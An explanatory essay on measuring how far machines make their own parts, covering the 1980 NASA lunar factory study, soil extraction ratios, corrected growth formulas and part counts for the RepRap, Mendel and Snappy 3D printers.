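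He suggests measuring complexity by the number of solid pieces, the number of operations or the energy needed to make something, or the length of the computer program that directs its manufacture. Adding up the pieces can understate the complexity of the whole, because a gearbox does things that a heap of gears can't. In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian counted the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems, and their version of the measure also reflects how evenly the complexity is spread.

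Suppose each of the robot cell's 1,880 home-made parts is a single solid piece and its 120 imported parts contain 8,000 pieces in total, so the cell has 9,880 pieces. If its most complex import is a control computer with 2,000 pieces, its degree of self-replication is 9,880 ÷ 2,000, or about 5.

If the cell can now assemble the computer from purchased pieces, its parts list grows from 2,000 entries to 3,999. It still makes only 1,880 of them, so its closure by count drops from 94 to 47 per cent even though it can do more than before. If the most complex remaining import has 200 pieces, the cell's degree of self-replication rises to about 49.

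A system can lose much of its manufacturing ability with little change in its degree of self-replication. If the original cell lost all its machine tools and bought every part, its degree would still be about 5, because the control computer would still be the most complex thing it received. The degree therefore needs to be reported with a closure ratio. Freitas and Merkle suggest measuring complexity by the number of bits needed to describe a part or subunit at the level of a blueprint. A chart of how many imported parts fall at each level of complexity would keep the result from depending on one item.

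### The disorder of the parts

Two cells with the same parts list can also face very different assembly jobs. One may take parts from marked places while the other has to dig them out of a bin. Chirikjian measures the difference with entropy, a quantity that grows as the possible arrangements become more numerous and more evenly likely. For arrangements with probabilities pᵢ,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

For positions and angles, which vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The difficulty of assembly is the fall in entropy between the loose parts and the finished machine:

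ΔS = S(loose) − S(assembled)

Suppose a flat plate may lie anywhere in a tray one metre square, at any angle, and the robot must place it to within a millimetre and a degree. There are 1,000 × 1,000 × 360 distinguishable positions, so putting the plate in the one correct position reduces entropy by about 28 bits. If a person first puts the plate in a holder that confines it to a 10-millimetre square and a 10-degree range, only 1,000 positions remain, and the robot supplies about 10 bits. The person has supplied the other 18, which would not be included in any closure ratio. People did much the same for the 2003 robot when they laid out its parts at known places.

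Symmetry also reduces the difficulty. Compared with a part that fits only one way, a square plate that fits in four orientations saves two bits, and Chirikjian's example of a cube, which has 24 correct orientations, saves about 4.6 bits. The measure covers finding and placing parts but not the force or skill needed to join them, so pressing in a tight bearing and dropping in a loose bolt could involve the same fall in entropy.

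### Errors to look for in an audit

Leaving fasteners off the parts list distorts some closure ratios far more than others. Suppose the robot cell's list omits 400 purchased screws and washers, of ten types, weighing 2 kg and costing $40 in total. Once the auditor adds them, closure by count falls from 94 to 78 per cent and closure by type from 75 to 71 per cent, while closure by mass and by value hardly change. If closure by count and by mass differ widely after such a correction, small items usually account for the difference.

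Tooling is easier to overlook because it never becomes part of the finished machine. The copy needs its own cutters, moulds and jigs before it can make anything. If these come in 40 types and the cell can make only ten, its closure by type is 160 out of 240, or 67 per cent. The auditor should also count the cutters that wear out while the cell makes the copy.

Spares and scrap reduce the output available for the copy. If the machines make 1,880 parts in a year, one in ten fails inspection, and the parent cell uses 100 good parts for its own repairs, then 1,592 are left for the copy and closure by count is 80 per cent. An auditor should therefore count only the good parts left after repairs, and include the extra imports that replace faulty deliveries.

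The largest error comes from counting a purchased subassembly as one part. The NASA team planned to demonstrate a robot assembling another robot arm from about two dozen subassemblies. Freitas and Merkle note that a comparable industrial arm, the PUMA, had about 500 distinguishable parts, with about 50 in the wrist alone. A workshop that bought the wrist as one of 24 subassemblies and made everything else could report 96 per cent closure, or 90 per cent if it counted the parts. The robot cell's 120 imports contain 8,000 pieces, and counting those pieces individually lowers its closure by count from 94 per cent to 19 per cent. Neither figure is the true one, but the auditor must break down purchased and home-made items to the same level.

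An auditor who inspects the finished copy may also mistake parts from a storeroom for newly made ones. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem, in which patterns on a grid either reproduce themselves or are copied by their surroundings. A true self-reproducer builds its offspring's machinery from its code, so the offspring inherit changes to the code but not changes to the machinery. The paper proves, in an abstract model, that observing an undisturbed run can't show whether a machine was built from its description or copied. The proof doesn't cover factories, but an auditor could borrow the method by changing the spacing of two holes in a digital drawing, without warning, and measuring the next part the cell delivers.

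## The closure figures from space-industry studies

The most quoted closure figures come from plans for lunar factories that nobody has built. The figures are calculations about materials, but readers can easily mistake them for measurements of machines that copied themselves.

In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years with ordinary machinery, but fewer than 20 with machinery that also made more of itself. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, joined the agency's summer study the following year and insisted that somebody work on the idea. Four participants left their assigned group to do so.

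### The lunar factory of 1980

The four started by assuming that their seed would weigh 100 tons and make 100 tons of its own components in a year. Both numbers were trial values for the design to meet, not results. Freitas and Gilbreath give several reasons for the mass. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. It also lay between an earlier 433-ton design for an interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that would copy only part of themselves. Some equipment also can't shrink much further. The smallest practical acid-leaching plant weighed about a ton, and the seed needed two slightly larger ones. The team chose the one-year deadline on similar grounds.

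After landing, five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs, making a floor 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the floor and carry soil to a chemical plant, which would dissolve it in hydrofluoric acid and separate the useful elements. Other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts, and mobile robots would install the new equipment around the rim, so the factory would grow outward as a disc. A roof of solar cells would supply the power. The team estimated how much each subsystem would have to weigh for the whole factory to produce 100 tons a year.

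| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.14 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

The team considered the design's feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated" because 100 tons falls inside this range, but the evidence for feasibility is thin. At the high end of the range, the factory would weigh 146 tons and make only 100 tons a year, so a copy would take about a year and a half. The total also omits the chip plant, which the team put at 3 tons in one place and 7 in another. The most uncertain estimate is for the parts-fabrication machines, which would have to make nearly every part of the copy. Their high estimate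 is about 150 times the low one.

### A million parts and no parts list

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, explains that proving parts closure would require listing every type of part in the seed and the number of each, then showing that the factory could make them all within a year. The team thought this would probably take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, while the whole summer study, with its four teams, took about 10,000. The team therefore called a rigorous demonstration "beyond the scope of the present study" and looked for a substitute.

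The team instead used a "typical part". Parts average about half a kilogram in a car and one kilogram in a large aircraft. To be cautious, the team assumed only 0.1 kilograms, which gives a 100-ton seed a million parts. A robot would cast most of them in plaster moulds. If its casting bay held 100 parts at a time, it would need to cast 10,000 batches a year, or one every 52 minutes. That leaves about 30 seconds to shape the mould for each part. The team judged this feasible because most parts would be simple or have a ready-made pattern.

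This is a reasonable first test of speed, and assuming smaller parts makes the test harder to pass. But it can't show whether the factory could make every kind of part. To address that, the team assumed that each type would recur 1,000 times, which gives about 1,000 types. If each recurred only 100 times, there would be 10,000 types, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either figure.

The team also argued from a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and hoses. They picked four of about 300 common processes: plaster casting, depositing metal from vapour, extruding fibres, and laser cutting. If these four processes could make everything on the list, they could probably make most of a lunar factory. I find the argument fairly persuasive for brackets and casings.

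It is much weaker for ball bearings, sensors and lenses, which aren't among the examples on the list. The factory would also have to copy its laser cutter, which raises the same difficulty. The team suggested that a laser could finish its own mirrors, but conceded that they did not yet have a satisfactory answer to whether the factory could make and assemble all its own parts.

They were more confident in their formal conclusions. They held that complete closure is achievable in principle, though partial closure might make more sense in the near term, and that engineers could start designing replicating systems with existing technology. They proposed four stages of demonstration. A robot would first copy itself from supplied parts, then make other products from supplied parts, then make the parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore and soil. NASA's next leadership didn't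 fund the plan, so it was never tested.

### How much soil a copy needs

The team got further with raw materials. In *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix, they listed the elements the machines would contain, added the chemicals needed to extract those elements, then added whatever was needed to make the chemicals, and continued until the list stopped growing, at 18 elements. This shows which elements the factory needs, but not whether lunar soil contains enough of each.

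Freitas and Zachary set out a calculation for the second question. Suppose a kilogram of finished machinery contains Oₙ kilograms of element n. A kilogram of soil contains Iₙ kilograms of the same element, and the chemical plant recovers a fraction Eₙ of it. Each kilogram of soil then yields Eₙ × Iₙ kilograms of the element, so the amount of soil needed per kilogram of machinery is

Rₙ = Oₙ ÷ (Eₙ × Iₙ)

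They call this the extraction ratio. Now suppose the factory actually processes R kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. It obtains R × Eₙ × Iₙ kilograms of element n, which is the same as Oₙ × R ÷ Rₙ. Any surplus of one element can't make up for a shortage of another, so the contribution of each element to closure is

Cₙ = Oₙ, if R is at least Rₙ

Cₙ = Oₙ × R ÷ Rₙ, if R is less than Rₙ

The factory's materials closure is the sum of Cₙ for all the elements. Closure reaches 100 per cent only when R equals the largest of the individual ratios. This assumes that the same soil passes through every extraction step in turn. If each element needed its own batch of soil, R would have to equal the sum of the ratios.

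Take an invented machine that is 98 per cent aluminium and 2 per cent copper, the copper being its wiring. In the NASA report's data, soil from the Moon's dark plains contains 6.8 per cent aluminium and 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the plant recovers 93 per cent of each. The two ratios are

R(aluminium) = 0.98 ÷ (0.93 × 0.068) ≈ 15.5

R(copper) = 0.02 ÷ (0.93 × 0.0000144) ≈ 1,493

| Soil processed per kg of machine | Aluminium supplied | Copper supplied | Materials closure |
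|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.316 kg | 0.0001 kg | 32% |
| 15.5 kg | 0.98 kg | 0.0002 kg | 98% |
| 750 kg | 0.98 kg | 0.01 kg | 99% |
| 1,493 kg | 0.98 kg | 0.02 kg | 100% |

Extracting 98 per cent of the machine's mass takes 15.5 kilograms of soil, and extracting the rest takes nearly 1,500 kilograms more. Once the machine has all its aluminium, each extra kilogram of soil adds only the copper it contains, about 13 milligrams. Closure by mass rises quickly while the common elements accumulate and then almost stops, because the missing elements make up a small part of the machine and an even smaller part of the soil.

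A designer can avoid the problem by wiring the machine with aluminium. The machine would then be fully closed at about 16 kilograms of soil. The NASA team similarly chose aluminium wire, insulated with threads of spun basalt.

### What the last few per cent cost

Freitas and Zachary applied the formula to three possible compositions for the factory. The first followed the materials that American industry consumed in the 1970s. The second was "demandite", an imaginary substance with the average mix of non-fuel resources people use. The third was the team's own estimate for the lunar factory.

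| Composition | Elements | R at full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 tons |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 tons |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 tons |

All three pass 90 per cent closure at an R of between 2 and 14. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that closing the remainder takes ten to a thousand times as much raw material. An online draft of Freitas and Zachary's paper says ten to ten thousand times, but the published ratios don't support the upper figure, because even going from 2 to 2,984 is only about a 1,500-fold increase. Both works conclude that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth.

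Processing more soil also takes more time or more machinery. An earlier design by Freitas, which would have extracted 84 elements from asteroid material at an R of 26,800, would have taken 500 years to copy itself. The NASA team thought that a factory could combine full closure with a one-year copying time only if R lay between about 10 and 100. Below 10, it would run short of rare but necessary elements such as hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine. The team expected simpler lunar plants, with ratios of 1.1 to 1.7, to reach no more than 60 to 90 per cent closure.

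The lunar factory's low ratio of 45 is therefore partly a product of its design. The team picked a trial value of 40 and asked whether the elements available at that value would be enough. Designing a factory around the available elements is good engineering, but it left little margin for hydrogen. At an R of 40, the soil would supply 200 kilograms of hydrogen a year, and the team's planned uses took 95 per cent of it. The team allowed the other 5 per cent for losses and warned that a major leak could jeopardise the whole system. Ice later discovered at the lunar poles makes hydrogen a less serious constraint for a factory built there.

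All three results share a larger limitation. The formula counts elements, so a kilogram of aluminium counts the same whether it is an ingot or a finished gearbox housing. A factory with an excellent chemical plant but no machine tools could have 100 per cent materials closure and be unable to make a single part. The calculation shows that lunar soil needn't prevent a factory from copying itself, but it doesn't measure how many of the parts the factory could make.

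### Where "90 to 96 per cent" comes from

Citing three sources from 1979 and 1980, Freitas and Gilbreath also report that earlier studies had found 90 to 96 per cent closure to be attainable for "specific nonreplicating production applications". This is probably the best-known figure in the subject, and it is easy to misread as meaning that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of itself.

One closure figure comes from General Dynamics Convair's *Lunar Resources Utilization for Space Construction* (1979), a study of solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to Earth. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS Built of Lunar Materials* (1984), the engineers started with a 10-gigawatt satellite designed entirely around parts from Earth, then substituted some materials and made small changes to the design until lunar material accounted for about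 90 per cent of the satellite's mass. The National Space Society reports that the Convair study found lunar resources would become cost-effective if industry built more than 30 satellites.

The 90 per cent figure is therefore the share of a satellite's mass that could come from the Moon. It does not cover the mining equipment, furnaces and assembly machines used to make the satellite. The River Rouge plant's nearly complete closure for cars has the same limitation. A power satellite is also a favourable case, because most of it is structure and solar cells that repeat over a huge area.

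The second source is MIT Space Systems Laboratory's *Extraterrestrial Processing and Manufacturing of Large Space Systems* (1979). Its engineers did design a factory, but it was for making large structures in space and as many of their working components as the available materials allowed. The third is a 1980 paper by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, a leading advocate of space settlement, and two colleagues. Freitas and Gilbreath don't say which of the three is the source of the 96 per cent figure.

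Other writers changed the figure's meaning when they repeated it. Freitas and Merkle write that the earlier studies found that 90 to 96 per cent of the required "factory mass" could come from lunar sources. The original claim was about satellites, not factories, and Freitas and Merkle note in the same passage that those studies had left out the idea of space industry making its own equipment. Anyone who uses the range as a benchmark for self-copying machines is applying it to something the General Dynamics engineers didn't calculate.

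O'Neill saw little point in complete closure. In 1990 he recommended that lunar machines copy only their heavy, repetitive components, since the complex ones are light and cheap to send from Earth. He thought the first partly self-replicating pilot plants could be running by 2000. None was running by then, so the timetables in these studies call for caution even where the arithmetic is sound.

### Starting with less than a factory

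The 1980 team wanted to land a complete seed. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes starting with equipment that can't copy itself at all. The first set weighs about 7.7 tons and includes excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People operate the robots from Earth. The set builds a second generation, which is cruder because it has to use poor alloys. Each later generation is more capable than the one before.

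| Generation | Who controls the robots | Electronics | Target share of electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, remotely or at a lunar outpost | Arrive inside finished machines | None |
| 2 | People on Earth | Imported as complete boxes; simple components made later | No figure given |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | Circuit boards made locally, chips imported | 90% |
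| 4 | Mostly the robots, under close supervision | Factory builds chip-making machines | 95% |
| 5 | The robots, under loose supervision | Chips made locally | 99% |
| 6 | The robots, almost entirely | Everything made locally | 100% |

The percentages apply only to electronics and are targets that the researchers entered into a spreadsheet. The model calculates what would follow if each generation met its target, but it provides no evidence that any generation could.

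The equipment list does allow a rough calculation of closure for the whole set. Electronics make up 390 kilograms of the first set's 7,675, or about 5 per cent. If a later set could make everything except its electronics, its closure by mass would be 95 per cent. The researchers assume that second-generation equipment weighs 2.5 times as much as the first, because of the poor alloys. If the electronics stayed the same weight and everything else became 2.5 times heavier, closure by mass would rise to 98 per cent, even though the machines would be worse and would depend on exactly the same imports.

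The mass that must be launched from Earth depends on how fast the industry grows. In the model, growth at the full manufacturing rate requires launching 41 tons in total and ends with up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. Half that rate requires 12 tons and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. If the robots take three times as long to do assembly work, the total launched rises to about 83 tons.

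All these totals depend on reaching full closure. If 5 per cent of the 40,000 tons had to come from Earth, that would be 2,000 tons, almost 50 times the planned launch mass. This is Metzger and colleagues' main argument for eventually making chips on the Moon, despite the heavy equipment required.

Their results also depend heavily on assumptions about speed. They assume that each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, but the commercial machines they surveyed managed only 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation might need ten years to build the next instead of two. They suggest making up the speed by casting many parts in printed moulds, which is plausible. Reducing usable sunlight from 70 to 40 per cent of the time cuts growth by more than a factor of ten. They describe their whole assessment as very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the people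 who would operate the robots.

In the half-speed version, the mass of equipment stays near 100 tons for several generations. The researchers suggest that this might be significant because it matches the mass of the NASA team's seed. The match is weak support for either figure, because the NASA team chose 100 tons as a trial value and the plateau appears only when the researchers deliberately hold manufacturing back in the model.

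Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada who wrote *Are self replicating machines feasible*, favours reducing what the factory has to make. He proposes lunar machines built from a short list of local materials, with electric motors for movement and vacuum tubes in place of silicon chips. A workshop can make tubes from metal, glass and ceramic, without a chip plant. This should reduce the number of new part types each added machine introduces, and the short list of materials keeps the extraction ratio low. But tubes are far bulkier than transistors and use more power, so a factory that ran on them could do much less computing.

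### The growth figures recalculated

The 1980 study is also the source of two growth figures that need correcting. The first is an output of a million tons a year after ten years, and the second is more than 4 billion tons a year after 18, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time of the study.

In the simpler version, each seed spends a year building one copy, so the number of seeds doubles every year. The first seed needs a year to unpack before it starts. The number of seeds N after T years therefore follows from

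T = 1 + log₂ N, or N = 2^(T − 1)

Each seed makes 100 tons a year, so N seeds should make 100 × N tons. The NASA report and Freitas and Zachary's draft both print 100 × log₂ N instead. For the 512 seeds that would exist after ten years, the printed formula gives 900 tons a year, but the correct figure is 51,200. The NASA report's own table agrees with the correct figure, so the error seems to be confined to the formula.

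The million tons comes from a faster version in which all the existing seeds work together on the next copy. With N seeds at work, the next one takes 1/N of a year. The published formula is

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This leaves out the year of unpacking. The first seed works alone, so the second seed takes a full year, the third takes half a year, the fourth a third of a year, and so on. That already accounts for the 1 at the start of the formula. With the unpacking year included, the time to reach N seeds is

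T = 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

A separate check confirms that the published result is too high. Under the team's assumptions, growth would be fastest if every kilogram of new machinery started work the moment it was finished. Even then, after one year of unpacking and nine of growth, output would be 100 × e⁹, or about 810,000 tons a year, compared with the published year-ten figure of 1.24 million.

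| Working years | Simple doubling | Cooperation, as published | Cooperation, with unpacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51,200 tons a year | 1.24 million | 455,000 |
| 18 | 13.1 million tons a year | 3.69 billion | 1.36 billion |

Even as published, the table's figure for year 18 is below the 4 billion tons in the text. The table's years are also working years, each equal to two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the two-week lunar night. The factory would therefore take 20 calendar years to reach the first row and 36 to reach the second.

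Every column also assumes full closure and machines that never wear out.

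## How much of itself a RepRap printer makes

People have built thousands of RepRap printers, but none of the lunar factories. The project also published a list of every part in its first model, so RepRap is the best-documented case of a real machine making some of its own parts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, founded the project in 2004. His doctoral student Ed Sells did most of the mechanical design of the first model, Darwin, and counted its parts in his thesis.

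### How Darwin printed parts for a second printer

Darwin is an open frame of steel rods, roughly a half-metre cube. A motor pushes a plastic filament 3 millimetres thick into a heated tube, where it melts and comes out through a half-millimetre nozzle. Belts move the nozzle over a flat bed, and it draws one thin layer of an object and fills it in with a hatch pattern. Threaded rods then lower the bed slightly, and the nozzle draws the next layer on top. A program on a home computer slices a digital model into layers and sends the movements to the printer.

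The printer can't check what it has made. If a strand is missing from one layer, the strand above it has no support and curls, and the errors build up until the part fails. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) calls this "printing on air". To prevent it, the team had to tune 51 quality-critical software settings, most of which affected one another. Volunteers around the world pooled their results in a shared spreadsheet. People supplied this knowledge as well as the motors, and the printer depended equally on both.

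A commercial 3D printer made the first Darwin's plastic parts. In 2008, a Darwin printed a set for a second machine in about 100 hours. Vik Olliver, a volunteer in New Zealand, then spent about 20 hours assembling the set with bought parts. The total cost was about £300. On 29 May 2008, the second printer made its first part, a belt tensioner for its own use, in about 20 minutes.

Jones and colleagues report that the second printer matched its parent within tolerance and worked just as well. Its owner can correct small errors with adjusting screws, so they need not accumulate across generations. But printing one small part is only weak evidence that a printer can make all the printed parts for another, and the third generation was still unfinished when Sells submitted his thesis in January 2009.

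### What the parts list contains

Sells reports that Darwin makes 48 per cent of its own parts, not counting fasteners. His parts table gives these totals:

| Category | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Printed plastic parts | 112 |
| Rods and threaded bars | 39 |
| Electronics, including wiring and power supply | 12 |
| Toothed pulleys, cast by hand | 7 |
| Everything else | 63 |
| **Total without fasteners** | **233** |
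| Nuts, bolts, screws and washers | 618 |
| **Total with fasteners** | **851** |

The 112 printed parts make up 48 per cent of the 233 items and 13 per cent of the 851. Nine of the printed parts are jigs and moulds used to build the printer.

The bought items include most of the parts that move, heat and control the printer: three stepper motors, which turn in small exact steps, a geared motor to push the filament, circuit boards, position sensors, cable, a heating wire, a temperature sensor, drive belts and the steel rods. The table counts each motor or circuit board as one item, however many components it contains, and also counts each of the 25 cable ties as one item, so the ties outnumber the motors and electronics combined.

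Sells defends leaving out the fasteners. Each joint needs at least two bolts, each with a nut and two washers, so every joint adds at least eight bought parts. He argues that most of the fasteners were there so that researchers could take the machine apart and change it, and that a finished product could use glue. This is a reasonable argument about what the printing process could achieve, but glue would also have to be bought. The printer that Olliver assembled had bolts, so 13 per cent describes that machine better by part count.

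Sells's list also allows a count by part type, and other members of the team published enough to estimate the shares by mass and cost. In July 2009 Chris Palmer printed 109 Darwin parts for a project called Factor e Farm. According to his blog, HydraRaptor (2009), the eight corner brackets weighed 291 grams, used $5.83 worth of plastic and made up 29 per cent of the total. The set therefore weighed about 1 kilogram and used about $20 worth of plastic. Sells gives Darwin's weight as 13 kilograms, while Jones and colleagues give 14 and put the cost of materials at €500.

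| Unit | Without fasteners | With fasteners |
|---|---|---|
| Part count | 48% | 13% |
| Part types | about 50% | about 40% |
| Mass | not available | 7 to 8% |
| Cost of materials | not available | about 3% |

Including the fasteners changes closure by part type the least, because all 618 belong to only about 23 types. The count treats each length of rod as a separate type, so grouping the rods together would raise the printed share somewhat. The printed share by cost is low partly because it includes only the raw plastic and not the 100 hours of printing. A finished set of printed parts is worth more, but there was hardly a market price to use. The first complete set made on one RepRap for another sold for a case of beer in Canada in November 2008.

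### The projections of 67 and 94 per cent

Two higher figures from the thesis often appear beside the 48 per cent, but they are projections. Sells estimated that a redesign could raise the share to 67 per cent using the existing printing process. Glue would replace the fasteners, and the machine would print its own springs, bed, toothed pulleys and cable clips. The clips, which would replace 25 bought cable ties, account for more than half of the increase, and without them the projected share would be 56 per cent.

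To reach 94 per cent, the printer would need three more tool heads, for hard resin, flexible plastic and a conductive alloy. It could then print its rods, belts and circuit boards. The table for this stage adds up to 195 printed parts out of 213, or about 92 per cent, slightly below the published figure.

A larger problem is that the 195 parts include six complete circuit boards. The alloy head could print the copper-like tracks on a board, but Sells didn't expect the chips, resistors, motors, cable or heating wire to be printable until the "far" future. If the six boards count as imports, the share falls to 89 per cent. It falls further if the auditor lists the chips and resistors individually.

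Sells expected the redesign to take about a year and the new heads about two, if volunteers concentrated on them. He also accepted that complete self-manufacture might be impossible. He pointed out that most animals can make only about half of the 20 amino acids they need for their proteins and must get the rest from food.

### Mendel and Snappy

The second RepRap model, Mendel, came out in 2009. Excluding fasteners, 46 per cent of its parts were printed, a slightly lower share than Darwin's, but Mendel was a better printer by most other measures. It cost €350 instead of €500, weighed half as much and could print larger objects. Because Mendel was so much lighter but contained almost the same volume of printed plastic, the printed share of its mass was nearly double Darwin's, at about 13 per cent compared with about 7 per cent, assuming both machines' printed parts were equally hollow. An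 assessor would therefore report a slight decline in self-replication if they counted parts, but a large increase if they measured mass.

Garth Minette, an American hobbyist, later set out to raise the printed share. His printer, Snappy, has a plastic frame that snaps together and moves on printed gears and toothed racks instead of belts. RepRapWiki's *Snappy* puts the printed share of version 1.1, from 2015, at 72 per cent by parts, and its *Snappy 3* puts the 2018 version at 79 per cent. An earlier version held the Guinness record for the most 3D-printed 3D printer.

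The wiki doesn't explain how it counted, but its lists allow a rough check. Snappy 3 has about 63 different printed parts and 18 bought items, or 30 bought items if its six screws and six nuts are included. If the printer uses each printed part only once, the printed share is 78 per cent without fasteners and 68 per cent with them. Both figures are higher if it uses some parts more than once. Including fasteners lowers Darwin's score by 35 percentage points but Snappy's by only about 10, so Minette's improvement doesn't depend on leaving fasteners out.

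Fewer fasteners also save work. ThingDoc's *Prusa Mendel iteration 2 Documentation* (2011) lists about 215 for a simplified Mendel, compared with Darwin's 618 and Snappy 3's 12. Minette told Butterman, in *Making a Self-Replicating 3D Printer*, that he could assemble a Snappy in two and a half hours, an eighth of the time Olliver needed for the second Darwin. Snapping parts together is quicker than bolting them, but the comparison overstates Snappy's advantage because Minette knew his own design well and Olliver was building the first machine of its kind.

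Minette's printer came to make more of its own parts by count, but plastic made up a smaller share of its cost. Version 1.1 used $85 worth of plastic in a $292 machine (29 per cent), while version 3 used $40 worth in a $216 machine (19 per cent). Cheaper plastic would lower that share without any change in what the printer could do.

The share by count is also easy to raise. Snappy's rises from 79 to 85 per cent if the count includes its cable chains, the jointed plastic guides that keep the wires tidy. A reader of Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, calculated that adding ten times as much unnecessary plastic would make the printer 96 per cent self-printed, and suggested listing the parts it still can't print. Minette had eliminated most of the cheap, simple bought parts but none of the difficult ones, so the list for Snappy 3 includes five motors, the control electronics, the wiring,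 the power supply and the heated nozzle assembly. Darwin's builders had to buy much the same items ten years earlier.

### Printed motors and circuits

Researchers have since started printing some of these difficult parts, though not yet in a form that a RepRap could use. *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi-Material Extrusion* (Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García, 2026) describes the first electric motor with every component printed. The team modified a commercial printer to handle five materials: a rigid insulating plastic, a flexible plastic, a conductive ink, and two magnetic composites, one for permanent magnets and one for coil cores. The printer made coils, magnets and springs, but the team had to magnetise the magnets and assemble the parts afterwards.

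MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* reports that a linear motor took about three hours to print and cost about 50 cents in materials. Its moving part slides back and forth by at most 318 micrometres, about a third of a millimetre, while a RepRap's nozzle has to cross a bed 200 millimetres wide. Printing rotary motors, the kind that drive a RepRap, is still one of the team's goals.

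The printer that made the motor is also more complicated than a RepRap. It has four extruders for different forms of material, and sensors and control software to switch between them accurately. A RepRap with the same equipment would import fewer motors, but it would also import conductive ink, magnetic pellets, extra extruders and a device to magnetise the magnets. Whether that brings it closer to making all its own parts depends on how many of these additions it could make.

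Bowyer told 3D Printing Industry that Sells made circuits for the RepRap project before starting his doctorate. Sells left channels in printed plastic and filled them with Field's metal, an alloy that melts in hot water. The metal replaces the wiring on a circuit board but not the components that switch current on and off.

In 2024 Cañada and Velásquez-García printed electronic components from plastic containing copper particles. Semiconductor Engineering's *3D-Printed Logic Gates and Resettable Fuses, Via Material Extrusion (MIT)* quotes their claim that these were the first active electronics made entirely by material extrusion. A large current heats the material and sharply raises its resistance. According to MIT, the researchers think this happens because the copper particles spread apart. The material conducts again when it cools, so it can act as a switch, and several switches can form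 a logic gate.

Such gates could regulate the speed of a motor, but they are still far from matching semiconductor transistors, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *MIT team takes a major step toward fully 3D printed active electronics*. A RepRap still needs bought chips for its control board, which has to time the steps of several motors while reading instructions and holding the nozzle at a steady temperature.

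### Why Bowyer relied on people

Bowyer modelled RepRap on living things that depend on one another, like the clover and the bumblebee in *Erewhon*, so he did not set out to remove every import. According to Jones and colleagues, he accepted that a machine on another planet would have to be self-sufficient, but saw little reason to build one that way on Earth.

He considered how a machine might depend on other species, whether by preying on them, living off their waste, or exchanging benefits with them, and he chose an exchange with people. The printer would make the parts, because machines can repeat accurate work that people can't, such as making the same bracket a hundred times to within a tenth of a millimetre. People would assemble the parts, because they are more dexterous than machines. In return, the printer would print useful goods for them, much as clover gives nectar to the bees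 that pollinate it.

This plan influenced the engineering. Bowyer's team rejected printing methods that needed a laser, because lasers were expensive and a printer probably couldn't make one. They rejected inkjet heads for similar reasons. Milling would have required a heavy, rigid base to withstand the cutting forces. Any parts the printer couldn't make had to be cheap and widely available, and a hardware shop sold nearly all of them except the motors and electronics. The team also released the designs under a free licence, because a fee for each copy would have discouraged copying.

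Bowyer wrote early on, in *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, that a successful RepRap would be a von Neumann universal constructor, a general-purpose manufacturing machine that can also reproduce itself. He later told Open Electronics that complete self-replication still made sense as an ultimate goal, but that he had "never been too bothered about the percentage". He added that people can make only 60 per cent of themselves.

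### From four machines to 2,500

At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps, all with parts from commercial printers. About a year and a half later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were 2,500 RepRaps and machines derived from them. The best evidence for the size of the population was sales of electronics kits, which the printers did not make themselves. Those sales set a lower limit of 2,000.

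Not all of this growth was replication. The estimate includes "RepStraps", machines that can print RepRap parts but can't make a significant fraction of their own. Two companies sold RepStraps with laser-cut frames, and Jones and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the 2,500 machines were RepStraps. Sells estimated in January 2009 that more than 1,000 Darwins existed, largely because a company was selling kits, and wrote that geometric growth through replication had "yet to happen". Palmer's set for Factor e Farm came from a different printer that he had built himself, because his Darwin wasn't ready in time.

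The increase still shows that a machine with low closure can spread quickly if the parts it can't make are cheap and people want the machine. Darwin made 13 per cent of its parts by count and less than a tenth of its mass, yet the number of related machines grew about 600-fold. Motors and rods were already on sale, the designs were free, and volunteers did the assembly. Closure would have predicted this growth poorly because the missing parts were easy to get. Closure would have mattered much more if suppliers had stopped selling stepper motors.

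Interest in printers did not give people a lasting reason to replicate them. According to Hackaday, self-replication "fell by the wayside" around 2011, when companies began competing to sell printers at a profit. Hackaday's readers said this was because a frame of aluminium or laser-cut plywood is cheaper than one that takes a hundred hours or more to print, and because bought rails are smoother and last longer than printed ones. XYZdims makes a similar point about factories, where moulding plastic parts is much faster than printing them.

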